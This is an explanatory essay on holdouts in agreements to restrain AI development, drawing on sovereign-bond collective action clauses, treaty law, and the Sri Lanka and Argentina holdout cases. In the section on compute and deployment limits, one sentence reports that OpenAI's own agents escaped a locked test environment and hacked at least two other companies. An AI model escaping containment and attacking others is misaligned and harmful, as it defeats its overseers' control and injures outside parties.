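# Holdouts and supermajority rules in agreements to restrain AI development

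## The holdout problem in bonds, treaties and AI limits

Agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) can be undone by holdouts, participants that refuse a deal most others accept. The same problem arises in lending to governments and in treaties. Several companies or states might each accept a limit if all their rivals did too, but one refusal can undo the arrangement. A holdout may want better terms, hope to gain from the others' restraint, or oppose the deal outright.

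In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world ever needs them. The signatories described each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and senior executives signed it, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The news site Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each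 has a reason not to. A lab that slows alone risks losing its market, and US policymakers fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs would share these limits so that cautious ones did not fall behind. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal does not yet explain how to deal with a holdout.

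### Lending to states without a bankruptcy court

A sovereign bond is a loan to a government, which promises to pay the holder interest and to return the sum borrowed on a fixed date. Because holders can sell their bonds, a government in financial trouble may owe money to thousands of creditors who have never met.

When a company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court can halt lawsuits against it and impose one plan on all the creditors, including those who voted against it. States have no such court, so a government that cannot pay has to negotiate. Creditors who dislike the outcome have weak remedies because states keep few commercial assets abroad that can be seized, as Alfaro (2015) explains in *Sovereign Debt Restructuring*.

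Governments have tried to fill the gap by treaty, but some states have resisted a remedy for holdout creditors. Schwarcz (2017), in *Sovereign Debt Restructuring and English Governing Law*, recounts that the United States opposed a mechanism proposed by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2014 the United Nations General Assembly voted to begin work on a legal framework, over the opposition of the United States and the European Union, and few observers thought it could succeed without them.

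Under some bond contracts, changing the principal, the interest rate or the payment date requires every holder's consent. Schwarcz defines the holdout problem in this setting as one or more creditors refusing a plan in order to extract more than their fair share. Many newer bonds contain a collective action clause, which lets a set majority of holders change the payment terms for all.

### Ten creditors and sixty units of money

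Suppose a government owes ten creditors 10 each and can pay 60 in total. If all ten accept 6, the government clears its debts and the creditors share the loss equally. If one creditor instead refuses, goes to court and collects its full 10, the other nine share the remaining 50 and get about 5.56 each. The refuser gains 4 and each of the others loses about 0.44. Every creditor can work this out, so each would rather be the refuser, and those who accept get less as more creditors refuse.

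| Creditors who refuse | Each refuser collects | Each accepting creditor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.56 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 6, before costs | – |

If everyone refuses, as in the last row, 60 still divides into ten shares of 6. These shares don't reflect the harm done in the meantime by years of litigation and an economy that shrinks while the government cannot borrow. If the disorder cuts what the government can pay from 60 to 40, each creditor ends up with 4, and all ten would have done better to sign.

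The temptation to refuse depends heavily on whether the refuser really collects 10. Alfaro argues that the usual account overstates this temptation, because suing a state is expensive, slow and uncertain, and can damage an investor's other business. Suppose a lawsuit costs 1, yields 10 with probability *p*, and otherwise yields nothing. Refusing beats accepting only if 10*p* − 1 is greater than 6, so the chance of winning must be above 70%. A pension fund with no experience of such cases may never rate its chances that highly. A fund that specialises in suing governments might, and Schwarcz cites research that found "a drastic rise of sovereign debt litigation" by holdout creditors. The difficulty of suing probably reduces the number of likely holdouts, but in the example one is enough.

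The government can also change this calculation beforehand by announcing that its offer lapses unless a minimum share of creditors accepts. If it requires all ten to accept, a lone refuser can no longer count on the other nine having settled, and may end up with the 4 from a disorderly default. But any creditor willing to take that risk can then block the whole deal.

### Consent in treaty law

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the outsider must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, meaning a practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law. That usually takes a long time and wide agreement.

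Under Article 40, an amendment to a treaty in force does not bind a party that declines to join it. The old text continues to govern relations between that party and the rest, so two versions of the treaty can apply at once. At the drafting stage, two-thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference can adopt a text under Article 9. Adoption settles only the wording, and each state still decides for itself whether to accept it. If the negotiating states have not agreed on when the treaty takes effect, Article 24 delays it until all of them have consented to be bound.

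Most of these rules are defaults. Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so states can agree in advance that a majority may bind everyone. A state that joins such a treaty consents once, to the voting rule, and is then bound even by decisions it opposes. An investor who buys a bond with a collective action clause makes much the same bargain.

### Voting no, staying out and leaving

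People often use "holdout" for three parties in different legal positions. The first is a member that votes no. It has joined the agreement and accepted the procedure, so the terms it signed determine whether the majority can bind it. If they require unanimity, it can block a decision alone. If they require a three-quarters majority, it and its allies need just over a quarter of the votes to do so, and Schwarcz notes that bondholders can buy a position of that size.

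An outsider never joined the agreement, so the members can't bind it by vote, however low the threshold. In the bond market, the outsider is the holder of a different bond, because a collective action clause ordinarily binds only the parties to the contract that contains it. For AI, the outsider might be a state that declined to sign a treaty, along with every company working under that state's laws. Members can offer an outsider something for joining or withhold something it needs.

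Some members leave an agreement after being bound by it for a time. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty as its terms allow or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 generally bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Once the withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 frees the state from further performance. Bonds have no real equivalent, because a holder who sells passes the same terms on to the buyer. AI companies can drop a voluntary pledge at will, and some have written pledges that loosen if a rival goes ahead.

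### What a refusal destroys

In the ten-creditor example, the nine who accepted still received 5.56 each. Those who accept a limit on AI might end up with nothing, because they give up profit or military advantage to avoid a danger that a single developer outside the limit may still cause. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention already provides for treaties of this type. If one party's serious breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself.

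Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers each give up 4 to avoid a disaster in which each would lose 20. If one breaks away, gains 6 and causes the disaster, the other nine each lose 24 in total. The one that broke away loses a net 14, but would have lost only 4 if it had kept to the limit. A developer that believed these figures would therefore not want to be the refuser. In the bond case, by contrast, the refuser keeps its 10 and is not harmed by the others' loss.

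Refusal becomes attractive if a developer holds either of two other beliefs. It may think disaster unlikely. With these numbers, breaking away is the better choice if the developer puts the chance that doing so causes a disaster below one half. Or it may expect somebody else to break away regardless, in which case it loses 4 by holding back and gains no protection. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which trust and verification can achieve much of what punishment achieves in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios's comparison fits best if the labs doubt the danger or value the lead above safety. The signatories of the July statement mostly stress the other worry, that nobody will stop alone.

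People also disagree about how many refusals matter. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the statement, thinks an agreement would initially need only the United States and China, since other countries would follow. A refuser far behind the leaders might take years to become dangerous, and a limit could still delay the danger until then. But Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are closing the gap, which would increase the number of parties whose refusal matters.

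The refuser's motive matters as much as its abilities. A halt like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would end the US lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. A government that objects to those effects might join in return for compensation or tighter limits on what inspectors may see. Other opponents reject the aim itself. Mowshowitz mentions critics who object to even the groundwork for a deal as "international tyranny", and it is hard to see what payment would persuade them. Bondholders nearly always want money, so some price will usually satisfy them. With AI, negotiators may not know which sort of refuser they face, because one that only wants better terms has an incentive to claim that it objects on principle.

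### Limits on compute and on deployment

Any agreement also needs something to limit. A compute limit caps the computing power developers may use to train or improve AI models. A deployment limit restricts the release or use of an existing model, for example by barring public access or admitting only approved customers. Outsiders can usually see a public release, but a deployment limit that covers only releases does not restrict a company's internal use of a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, which a ban on public release would not have prevented.

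Compute is comparatively easy to count because it comes from physical machines. The total is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the running time. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). An inspector could check that figure against the hardware and the electricity bill.

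Capability has no such unit. Tests of it become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The Understanding AI newsletter traced scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and errors in the questions limit scores to about 93%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR describe the same problem in measuring the abilities that matter most for automating AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

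OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Perplexity misses what later stages add. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but capability ratings of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Scores also depend on how a developer splits text into units, which makes labs hard to compare, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could game the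 measure, but they still think a perplexity limit would be better than none.

Compute is easy to add up, but somebody must decide which work counts toward the total. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to cap the compute that companies spend on making models more capable while leaving them free to spend it on safety research. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the cap, so they propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be even simpler, but would also restrict safety research.

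Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, because better software gets the same ability out of fewer operations. The research group Epoch AI calls this software efficiency, and a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it a very large part of the recent acceleration. A fixed cap would allow more capable models every year as software improves. The members would have to keep lowering it, and under the default rule of Article 40, any member could decline each reduction.

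## How a majority binds the minority within one bond issue

New York law governs about 52% of international sovereign bonds by value and English law about 45%, according to IMF figures that Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund (2025) cite in *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution*. Until 2003, a single bondholder could nearly always refuse new payment terms under New York law, while a large majority could often overrule such a bondholder under English law.

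### Why New York contracts required unanimity

The New York practice began with company bonds. In the 1930s US regulators found that insiders had used majority votes to push small investors into poor settlements, and Congress responded in 1939 with the Trust Indenture Act. Under Section 316(b) of the Act, no majority can take away a holder's right to receive principal and interest on the due date, or to sue for them, without that holder's consent. A company that cannot pay must therefore get every bondholder to agree to new payment terms or go to a bankruptcy court.

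The Act exempts bonds issued by foreign governments, but New York lawyers copied its unanimity rule into sovereign contracts anyway. That rule was designed for borrowers that could use a bankruptcy court, which governments could not. English lawyers had been writing majority voting into company bonds since the late nineteenth century, and they did the same in sovereign bonds.

Standard contract terms rarely change, even when better ones exist. The usual explanation, which Gelpern and Gulati set out in *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, is that investors value a term because they know it and expect others to keep using it. A government that departs from the standard form has to explain the new term to buyers and can't be sure how a judge will read it.

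### An unnoticed clause and a famous one

In June 1997 a developing country sold New York law bonds that let holders of 75% of the debt change the main financial terms, and almost nobody noticed. Bulgaria, Kazakhstan, Egypt, Lebanon and Qatar were among the early users of such clauses, in bonds aimed at European buyers and exempt from registration with the US securities regulator. The economists Gugiatti and Richards later found that the governments themselves seemed unaware of the change or indifferent to it. London offices of New York law firms had drafted the contracts, apparently copying the voting terms from an English form.

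Mexico's twelve-year bond of February 2003 had the same 75% threshold for payment terms, and this time the bond drew front-page coverage and the attention of finance ministers. More than two dozen countries followed, including Brazil, South Korea, Turkey and South Africa. By February 2006, bonds with majority clauses made up 60% of the outstanding stock, up from 40% three years earlier.

The voting rule was the same in both cases, so the circumstances must explain the difference. In September 2001, with Argentina close to default, US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill publicly called for an international bankruptcy mechanism for states. Two months later Anne Krueger, the second-ranking official at the IMF, proposed creating one by treaty. Investors and borrowing governments both disliked the idea. O'Neill's own deputies preferred to put majority voting into bond contracts, but he would not let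 them block the IMF plan, so the US government backed both for more than a year.

Industry groups offered to accept collective action clauses (CACs) if the IMF plan was dropped. At a tense meeting in September 2002, the United States refused to drop it, and Mexico's finance minister reportedly said, "Forget it, we are never doing CACs!" Mexico adopted the clauses five months later. Most of the people Gelpern and Gulati interviewed linked the shift to the IMF proposal, and only three thought it might have happened without that threat.

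Mexico also had its own reasons. Seven creditor associations had published model clauses with a threshold of 85% to 90%. If a weaker borrower had adopted those terms first and paid extra to do so, Mexico might have been stuck with the precedent, so it moved early and chose 75%. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, large investors such as the fund manager Pimco had told Mexico in advance that they would buy. Mexico was also one of four countries that together made up more than half of the main index of emerging-market debt, so most investors in that debt would have to read its contract.

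Gelpern and Gulati collected more than 100 accounts and believe they reached over half of the people directly involved. They warn that memories had faded and that hindsight may have affected the answers. Many of the people they spoke to had publicly claimed credit for the reform, yet strikingly few thought the clause itself important. No official from an emerging-market government said they had adopted it because it could change the course of a crisis. The episode is good evidence of how a contract term spreads, but much weaker evidence of whether the term works.

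### How the vote works

Changing the contract's "reserved matters" takes a higher majority than changing its other terms, usually 75%. Reserved matters include the principal, the interest rate, the payment dates and the currency. The voting threshold is also a reserved matter, because otherwise a smaller majority could lower it and then cut the payments.

Other terms need a smaller majority, which once gave governments a way around unanimity. In an exchange offer, a government asks holders to swap their old bonds for new ones. Before they swap, holders who accept can vote to strip the old bonds of protections. Anyone who refuses is then left with a bond that is hard to enforce or sell. Lawyers call these votes exit consents, and Ecuador had used them aggressively shortly before Mexico's issue. As a concession to creditors, Mexico raised the threshold for most non-payment terms from 50% to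 two-thirds, and required 75% to change the bond's ranking or the government's waiver of immunity from lawsuits.

Holders vote in proportion to the principal they own. The contract excludes bonds that the government owns or controls, directly or through its agencies, since a debtor could otherwise buy its own bonds cheaply and vote for its own relief. Suppose a series has $1 billion outstanding and the government controls $100 million of it. The government then needs votes from 75 percent of the remaining $900 million, or $675 million, and a holder with just over $225 million can stop the change. Drafters have to decide what counts as control, because a state-owned bank or pension fund may vote as the finance ministry wishes without any formal instruction. A private local bank that depends on the government's goodwill may do the same, but the exclusion doesn't cover it.

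New York clauses generally measure the 75% against all outstanding principal, so ignoring the vote has the same effect as voting no. English law bonds traditionally hold the vote at a meeting and count only the votes cast there. The meeting needs a quorum, which is a minimum share of the principal that must be present. For changes to payment terms, the quorum is commonly 75%, falling to 25% at a second meeting if the first lacks a quorum.

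Turnout therefore matters a great deal in the English form. With $1 billion outstanding and exactly 75% present, $562.5 million in favour binds everybody, and just over $187.5 million against blocks the resolution. At a second meeting with only 25% present, $187.5 million can bind the whole series, and just over $62.5 million can block. A hostile holder with more than a quarter of the bonds could deny the first meeting a quorum by staying away, but it would do better to attend the second, where its votes alone would be enough to block.

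Once the vote passes, the new terms replace the old ones in every bond of the series. A holder who voted no, or who never heard about the vote, now owns a bond that promises the reduced amount and can recover only that amount by suing. In the earlier example of ten creditors owed 10 each, a clause with a 75% threshold would let eight of them impose the payment of 6 on the other two, who would gain nothing by refusing.

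### Choosing the threshold

A 51% threshold would make holdouts much rarer, while a 99% threshold would leave them nearly as strong as before. In *Optimal Collective Action Clause Thresholds* (2005), Haldane, Penalver, Saporta and Shin treated the choice of threshold as a trade-off for the borrower. A higher threshold forces the government to pay more in a restructuring, but lenders who expect this will accept a lower interest rate when they lend. The best threshold depends on the borrower, particularly its creditworthiness and attitude to risk.

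In a simple example with invented numbers, the lowest offers that creditors would accept are spread evenly from 40 to 80 cents per dollar. To win a share *q* of the votes, the government must offer 40 + 40*q* cents. A one-year loan has a 10% chance of ending in a restructuring, and lenders want an average return of 4%, so they need an interest rate *r* that satisfies 0.9(1 + *r*) + 0.1*x* = 1.04, where *x* is the payment in a restructuring, in dollars.

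| Share that must accept | Offer needed, cents per dollar | Interest rate lenders require |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 8.9% |
| Two-thirds | 66.7 | 8.1% |
| 75% | 70 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 76 | 7.1% |
| 100% | 80 | 6.7% |

On average the government pays the same in every row, because lenders always expect 1.04 back for each dollar lent. If the threshold only moved payments between good times and bad, a government indifferent to risk would not care what the threshold was. A government that dreads a crisis would choose a low threshold and pay higher interest in normal years, much like an insurance premium.

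The threshold can also change how often crises happen. If easy restructuring tempts the government to default, and the chance of default at the 50% threshold rises from 10% to 15%, lenders will want 11.8% interest instead of 8.9%. The country will also suffer the damage of default more often. These effects are the main argument for making restructuring somewhat difficult.

A threshold can also be so high that it hurts the creditors it is meant to protect. If the government can pay at most 72 cents on the dollar, its best offer will satisfy 80% of creditors. A 90% threshold would block that deal, and if lenders would recover only 30 cents without one, they will demand 12.2% interest when they first lend.

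If this reasoning is right, borrowers should choose different thresholds, and some did. Brazil's first such bonds, in 2003, required 85%. But most of the New York issues after Mexico's used 75%, the figure already familiar from English contracts. Governments as different as Turkey and South Korea probably did not each work out that 75% was best for them, so custom more likely explains the choice.

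The example also leaves out that an investor can buy a blocking minority after the government gets into trouble and the price of its bonds has dropped. At 60 cents on the dollar, a blocking stake in a $1 billion series costs about $60 million if the threshold is 90%, $150 million if it is 75%, and $200 million if it is two-thirds. Lowering the threshold or enlarging the pool of votes makes blocking more expensive.

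### Do the clauses raise borrowing costs?

Every early adopter Gelpern and Gulati interviewed had worried that its country would pay a penalty for innovating. Economists had been testing for such a penalty since before Mexico's issue, mostly by comparing New York law bonds with English law bonds, which they used as a proxy for bonds with majority voting.

Eichengreen and Mody compared interest rates at the time of issue in *Do Collective Action Clauses Raise Borrowing Costs?* (2004) and found that majority clauses lowered costs for creditworthy borrowers and raised them for weak ones. They interpret this to mean that investors welcome an orderly procedure when the borrower is sound, but suspect that a weak borrower will use it. Becker, Richards and Thaicharoen also looked at prices in later trading in *Bond Restructuring and Moral Hazard* (2003), and found no increase in borrowing costs for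 either group.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because governments choose which law to borrow under, and a country that issues in London may differ from one that issues in New York in ways the data don't capture. The early New York law bonds with majority clauses avoid part of this problem, and Gugiatti and Richards found no effect on their yields. But if buyers never noticed the clauses, that finding is weak evidence of what they would have charged had they noticed.

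Better evidence came from the euro area, whose members had to include collective action clauses in new bonds from January 2013. In *The Price of Law*, Carletti, Colla, Gulati and Ongena (2021) compared bonds of the same government, under the same domestic law, with and without the clause, and found that those with it traded at lower yields. These were mostly richer countries whose parliaments could otherwise have rewritten the bonds by statute, so investors may have seen the clause as protection. The result may therefore not carry over to an emerging-market government borrowing in New York. The studies make it unlikely that the clauses raise borrowing costs in general, but whether the weakest borrowers pay a little more is still in dispute.

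### Hamilton Reserve Bank v. Sri Lanka

A clause that counts votes within one series protects that series only if nobody buys a quarter of it. In 2012 Sri Lanka sold bonds paying 5.875% and due on 25 July 2022. The issue totaled $1 billion, according to the law-firm blog Restructuring GlobalView. Hamilton Reserve Bank, a small bank in the Caribbean state of St Kitts and Nevis, says it bought more than $250 million of the bonds between August 2021 and April 2022, according to *Hamilton Reserve Bank Ltd. v. The Democratic Socialist Republic of Sri Lanka* (Cote 2024), an opinion by the New York federal judge hearing the case.

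In the spring of 2022 Sri Lanka suspended payment on its foreign debts, its first default. On 4 May a bank that held some of the country's bonds demanded that the government exempt them from the suspension and pay at once. Sri Lanka refused, and in June, a month before the bonds fell due, the bank sued for full principal and interest. Bloomberg Law's *Sri Lanka Sued by Bondholder in US After Historic Default* (2022) noted that holding more than 25% of the issue would probably let the bank block any change to the terms.

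Counterpoint's *A Sri Lankan Debt Twist* (2023) puts the bank's claim at $250,190,000. If every other holder had voted for new terms, their $749,810,000 would have fallen just $190,000 short of the required 75%. Any bonds the government controlled would have been excluded from the count, making the bank's share larger.

The contract also dated from 2012, and Wigglesworth points out in *US govt intervenes in Hamilton lawsuit* that a bond of that age lacks some of the clauses that later became common. Those clauses can count votes across several bond series together. The bank's stake would have been about 2% of Sri Lanka's roughly $12.5 billion of outstanding international bonds.

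Sri Lanka could not outvote the bank, so it had to fight it in court. In September 2022 its lawyers asked for the suit to be dismissed, calling it an attempt to "jump ahead of other foreign creditors" (Bloomberg Law, *Sri Lanka Asks US Court to Dismiss Bondholder Suit Over Default*, 2022). The bank also wanted an order requiring Sri Lanka to pay it rateably alongside other creditors, a remedy that Argentina's holdouts had made famous. In June 2023 the bank asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

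The US government then sided with Sri Lanka. In October 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2023), which supported a six-month pause while the country negotiated with its creditors, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Stays Debt Litigation Against Sri Lanka at U.S. Request* explains. Judge Denise Cote granted a stay on 1 November 2023 after weighing two American interests, orderly debt restructuring through the IMF and the enforcement of contracts. Her stay delayed the judgment itself, whereas some earlier courts had let creditors win a judgment and delayed only its collection, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Stays Lawsuit Against Sri Lanka to Allow Debt Restructuring to Proceed*.

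The pause lasted until 15 January 2025, well beyond the original six months, and the bank renewed its motion two days later. By then the dispute had moved to who really owns the bonds. Sri Lanka argues that the bank may hold them for someone else, possibly its own parent company. In April 2025 Cote allowed the government to look for evidence and observed that the bank may have no right to sue if it is not the beneficial owner, as The Morning's *SL allowed to probe real ownership of defaulted bonds claimed by HRB* reports. The bank says that it owns the bonds and that the search has found nothing to the contrary. It calls the requests for more evidence a delaying tactic, according to Fernando (2026), in *HRB claims lack of evidence challenging ISB ownership*.

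On 13 March 2026, Cote overruled the bank's objections and let Sri Lanka add further expert testimony on ownership (Fernando 2026, *SL-HRB litigation*). Ten days later she adopted the government's timetable for the remaining summary judgment briefs, which required Sri Lanka to file by 24 June, the bank to respond by 15 July and Sri Lanka to reply by 29 July (Fernando 2026, *Order issued in favour of SL in HRB dispute*). When she set those dates, nearly four years after the bank sued, the court had not decided whether the bank could collect.

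The bank did not stop the wider restructuring. Daily FT's *Govt. briefs bondholders, says 94% of debt restructured* reports that by August 2026 Sri Lanka had agreed terms with just under 99% of its external creditors. A judge's stay and a dispute over ownership held the bank off, and the majority clause in the 2012 contract played no part. If the ownership argument fails, the bank can still press its claim for the full $250 million.

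## Argentina's holdout creditors in court, 2001–2016

Argentina stopped paying its foreign creditors in December 2001, then the largest default in history. The Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end debt saga* (2016) puts the total at nearly $100 billion, including roughly $80 billion in bonds that the government later tried to replace. It had sold many of these bonds under a 1994 New York law contract with the old unanimity rule, so it had to persuade each creditor to swap them for new ones.

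### Two offers and a law against settling

Argentina had agreed with the IMF to negotiate with its creditors and to make its offer conditional on a minimum share of them accepting, but according to Alfaro it did neither. It presented its 2005 offer as final and left out the interest that had built up since the default. National Law Review puts the value of its offers at 25 to 29 cents on the dollar. Argentina warned in the prospectus that unexchanged bonds "may remain in default indefinitely", according to Cadwalader's *US Second Circuit Requires Argentina to Pay Defaulted Sovereign Debt*. Also in 2005, Argentina's congress passed the "Lock Law", which barred the government from settling with anyone who refused the offer.

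Holders of 76% of the debt accepted the offer. Alfaro notes that the rate was 98% for bonds held in Argentina, where the government had considerable leverage over banks and pension funds, and 63% for bonds held abroad. These figures imply that about 37% of the debt was held in Argentina. If acceptances had been votes, they would have narrowly met a 75% threshold applied to all the bonds together, even though holders of more than a third of the foreign-held debt rejected the offer.

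Elliott Associates, a hedge fund, and other plaintiffs then tried to seize some of the old bonds that accepting creditors had handed in for cancellation, which would have deprived Argentina of the debt reduction. They failed, but the attempt delayed the exchange by about three months, according to Makoff's *The Case for CAC-Based Reforms*.

In 2010 Argentina suspended the Lock Law and made a second, slightly less attractive offer, which raised total participation to 91%. Alfaro thinks some of the new acceptances came from traders who had bought the defaulted bonds cheaply and could exchange them at a profit, and some from holdouts who had lost faith in the courts.

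### The funds that refused

The largest holdout was NML Capital, a subsidiary of Elliott Management, the hedge fund firm run by Paul Singer. NML sued over more than $600 million in principal, according to *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018). Other holdouts included Aurelius Capital (run by a former Elliott employee), Davidson Kempner, Bracebridge Capital and the Dart family. Thousands of small investors also sued, and thirteen individuals were among the plaintiffs who won alongside NML.

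Some of the plaintiffs bought their bonds as early as 1998 and others as late as 2010, according to Custodio's *Second Circuit Construes Pari Passu Clause in Argentine Bond Issuance*. Those who bought after 2001 got defaulted debt at a steep discount. NML did not publish what it paid. In 2014 Argentina's government said the fund had spent $48.7 million, mostly in 2008, on bonds for which the courts would award it $832 million, about 17 times as much. Those figures come from the fund's opponent in the lawsuit, but the bonds were certainly cheap in 2008.

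The legal doctrine of champerty, which prohibited buying a debt mainly to sue over it, long hindered this business. US courts rejected champerty as a defence when the Dart family sued Brazil in the 1990s. New York effectively abolished the doctrine in 2004 after lobbying by hedge funds, according to Schumacher and colleagues.

### Judgments nobody could collect

The holdouts won judgments against Argentina fairly easily, because it had plainly broken its contracts and had agreed that New York courts could hear disputes, but collecting the money was much harder. US law protects most property of foreign states, and creditors can generally seize only assets in the United States that the foreign government uses for commerce. The holdouts tried to seize presidential aircraft, central bank funds, Argentina's stake in a satellite launch by SpaceX and dinosaur fossils on display in Europe. In 2012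 they persuaded Ghana to detain the *Libertad*, a naval training ship, but it was soon released. Courts rejected most of these attempts.

Elliott had already collected from Peru in another way. In the 1990s it bought Peruvian bank debt with a face value of about $20.7 million for some $11.4 million, then sued for full payment. It argued that Peru's pari passu clause, a promise that the debt would rank equally with its other debts, prohibited Peru from paying creditors who had accepted a restructuring while paying Elliott nothing. In September 2000 a court in Brussels agreed and blocked an interest payment about to pass through Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades. To avoid defaulting on all its restructured bonds, Peru paid Elliott about $58 million.

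Elliott won, but no court gave the clause a full hearing, because the Brussels judges heard only Elliott's side and Peru then settled. Over the following decade, several other creditors tried the same tactic but failed to interrupt a payment, and Belgium passed legislation to hinder such suits.

### What the equal ranking clause required

Pari passu clauses are standard in government bonds, but lawyers had long disagreed about what they meant. On a narrow reading, the borrower promises only not to make the debt legally junior to its other debts. On the broader reading that Elliott used against Peru, it must also pay equally ranked creditors in proportion to what they are owed. Argentina's 1994 contract gave the broader reading some support, because it required the government's *payment obligations* to rank "at least equally" with its other foreign debt.

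NML raised the argument against Argentina in October 2010. In December 2011 Judge Thomas Griesa, who heard the Argentine cases in New York, ruled that the country had broken the clause, and two months later he ordered it to pay NML whenever it paid the creditors who had accepted the new bonds. An appeals court upheld the ruling in October 2012, citing Argentina's conduct as a whole. The country had defaulted on the old bonds, passed the Lock Law forbidding payment on them, and kept paying interest on the new ones. Alfaro quotes the law professor Anna Gelpern, who warned in 2005 that holdouts would use the law this way.

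Griesa required a "ratable payment". Whenever Argentina paid some percentage of what was due on the new bonds, it had to pay the plaintiffs the same percentage of what was due to them. The old contract made the whole principal payable at once after a default, so the plaintiffs were owed about $1.33 billion, while holders of the new bonds were owed only the latest interest instalment. To pay that instalment in full, Argentina would also have to pay NML and the other plaintiffs the whole $1.33 billion.

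Argentina argued that paying the holdouts in full was unfair to the creditors who had accepted its restructuring offers. In *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013), Judge Barrington Parker of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit answered that each creditor was getting what its own contract provided. The plaintiffs had kept their original claims, while the other creditors had exchanged theirs for new ones.

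### From Argentina to the clearing systems

Griesa's order worked because Argentina could not pay the holders of the new bonds without help from financial institutions that feared a US judge. The government itself had announced that it would disobey. Its lawyer told the appeals court that Argentina "would not voluntarily obey" Griesa's orders, and President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner promised not to pay the "vulture funds" a single dollar.

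Argentina sent interest on the new bonds to their trustee, Bank of New York Mellon. The bank forwarded it to the bonds' two registered owners, which held the bonds on behalf of investors. Those owners transferred the money to clearing systems such as the Depository Trust Company, which credited the investors' banks and brokers.

Griesa formally enjoined only Argentina, but under US procedural rules an injunction also binds anyone who knows of it and actively helps the enjoined party break it. He listed the trustee, the registered owners and the clearing systems as likely helpers. He exempted banks that only relay transfers, a role New York law protects. Clearing houses warned that they would have to search all their transactions and delay unrelated payments. The appeals judges thought this unlikely, because each payment on the new bonds carried an identifying code and banks already screen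 transfers for sanctions. Some investors with bonds paid in euros said their money never passed through the United States. The appeals court told them that the firms handling the money could raise that point if Griesa ever summoned them.

By then the case worried several governments. The US government warned in a December 2012 brief that the order "could adversely affect U.S. foreign relations", according to Hughes Hubbard's *Crying for Argentina*. France supported Argentina's request for a Supreme Court hearing, arguing that the ruling gave creditors a strong reason to reject voluntary deals.

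### The 2014 default and the promise of any better offer

On 16 June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal and, in a separate case, let NML demand information about Argentine assets around the world, according to ASIL's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Certiorari and Affirms Discovery in Bondholder Litigation*. Ten days later Argentina sent Bank of New York Mellon $539 million for interest due at the end of the month. Griesa forbade the bank to pass the money on, and the bank kept it. When the 30-day grace period ended on 30 July, Argentina was in default to creditors it had tried to pay. Argentina then passed a law to move the payments to Buenos Aires, and on 29 September Griesa held the country in contempt, according to Financier Worldwide's *Argentina's priority payment on its restructured sovereign debt*.

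Argentina said that a clause in the new bonds, called Rights Upon Future Offers, prevented it from simply paying the holdouts. If the government voluntarily made them a better offer before the end of 2014, everyone who had already accepted the new bonds could claim the same terms. In 2005 the clause had reassured creditors who feared that others would get more by settling later. It also made waiting less attractive, because holdouts could expect any better offer to be very expensive for Argentina.

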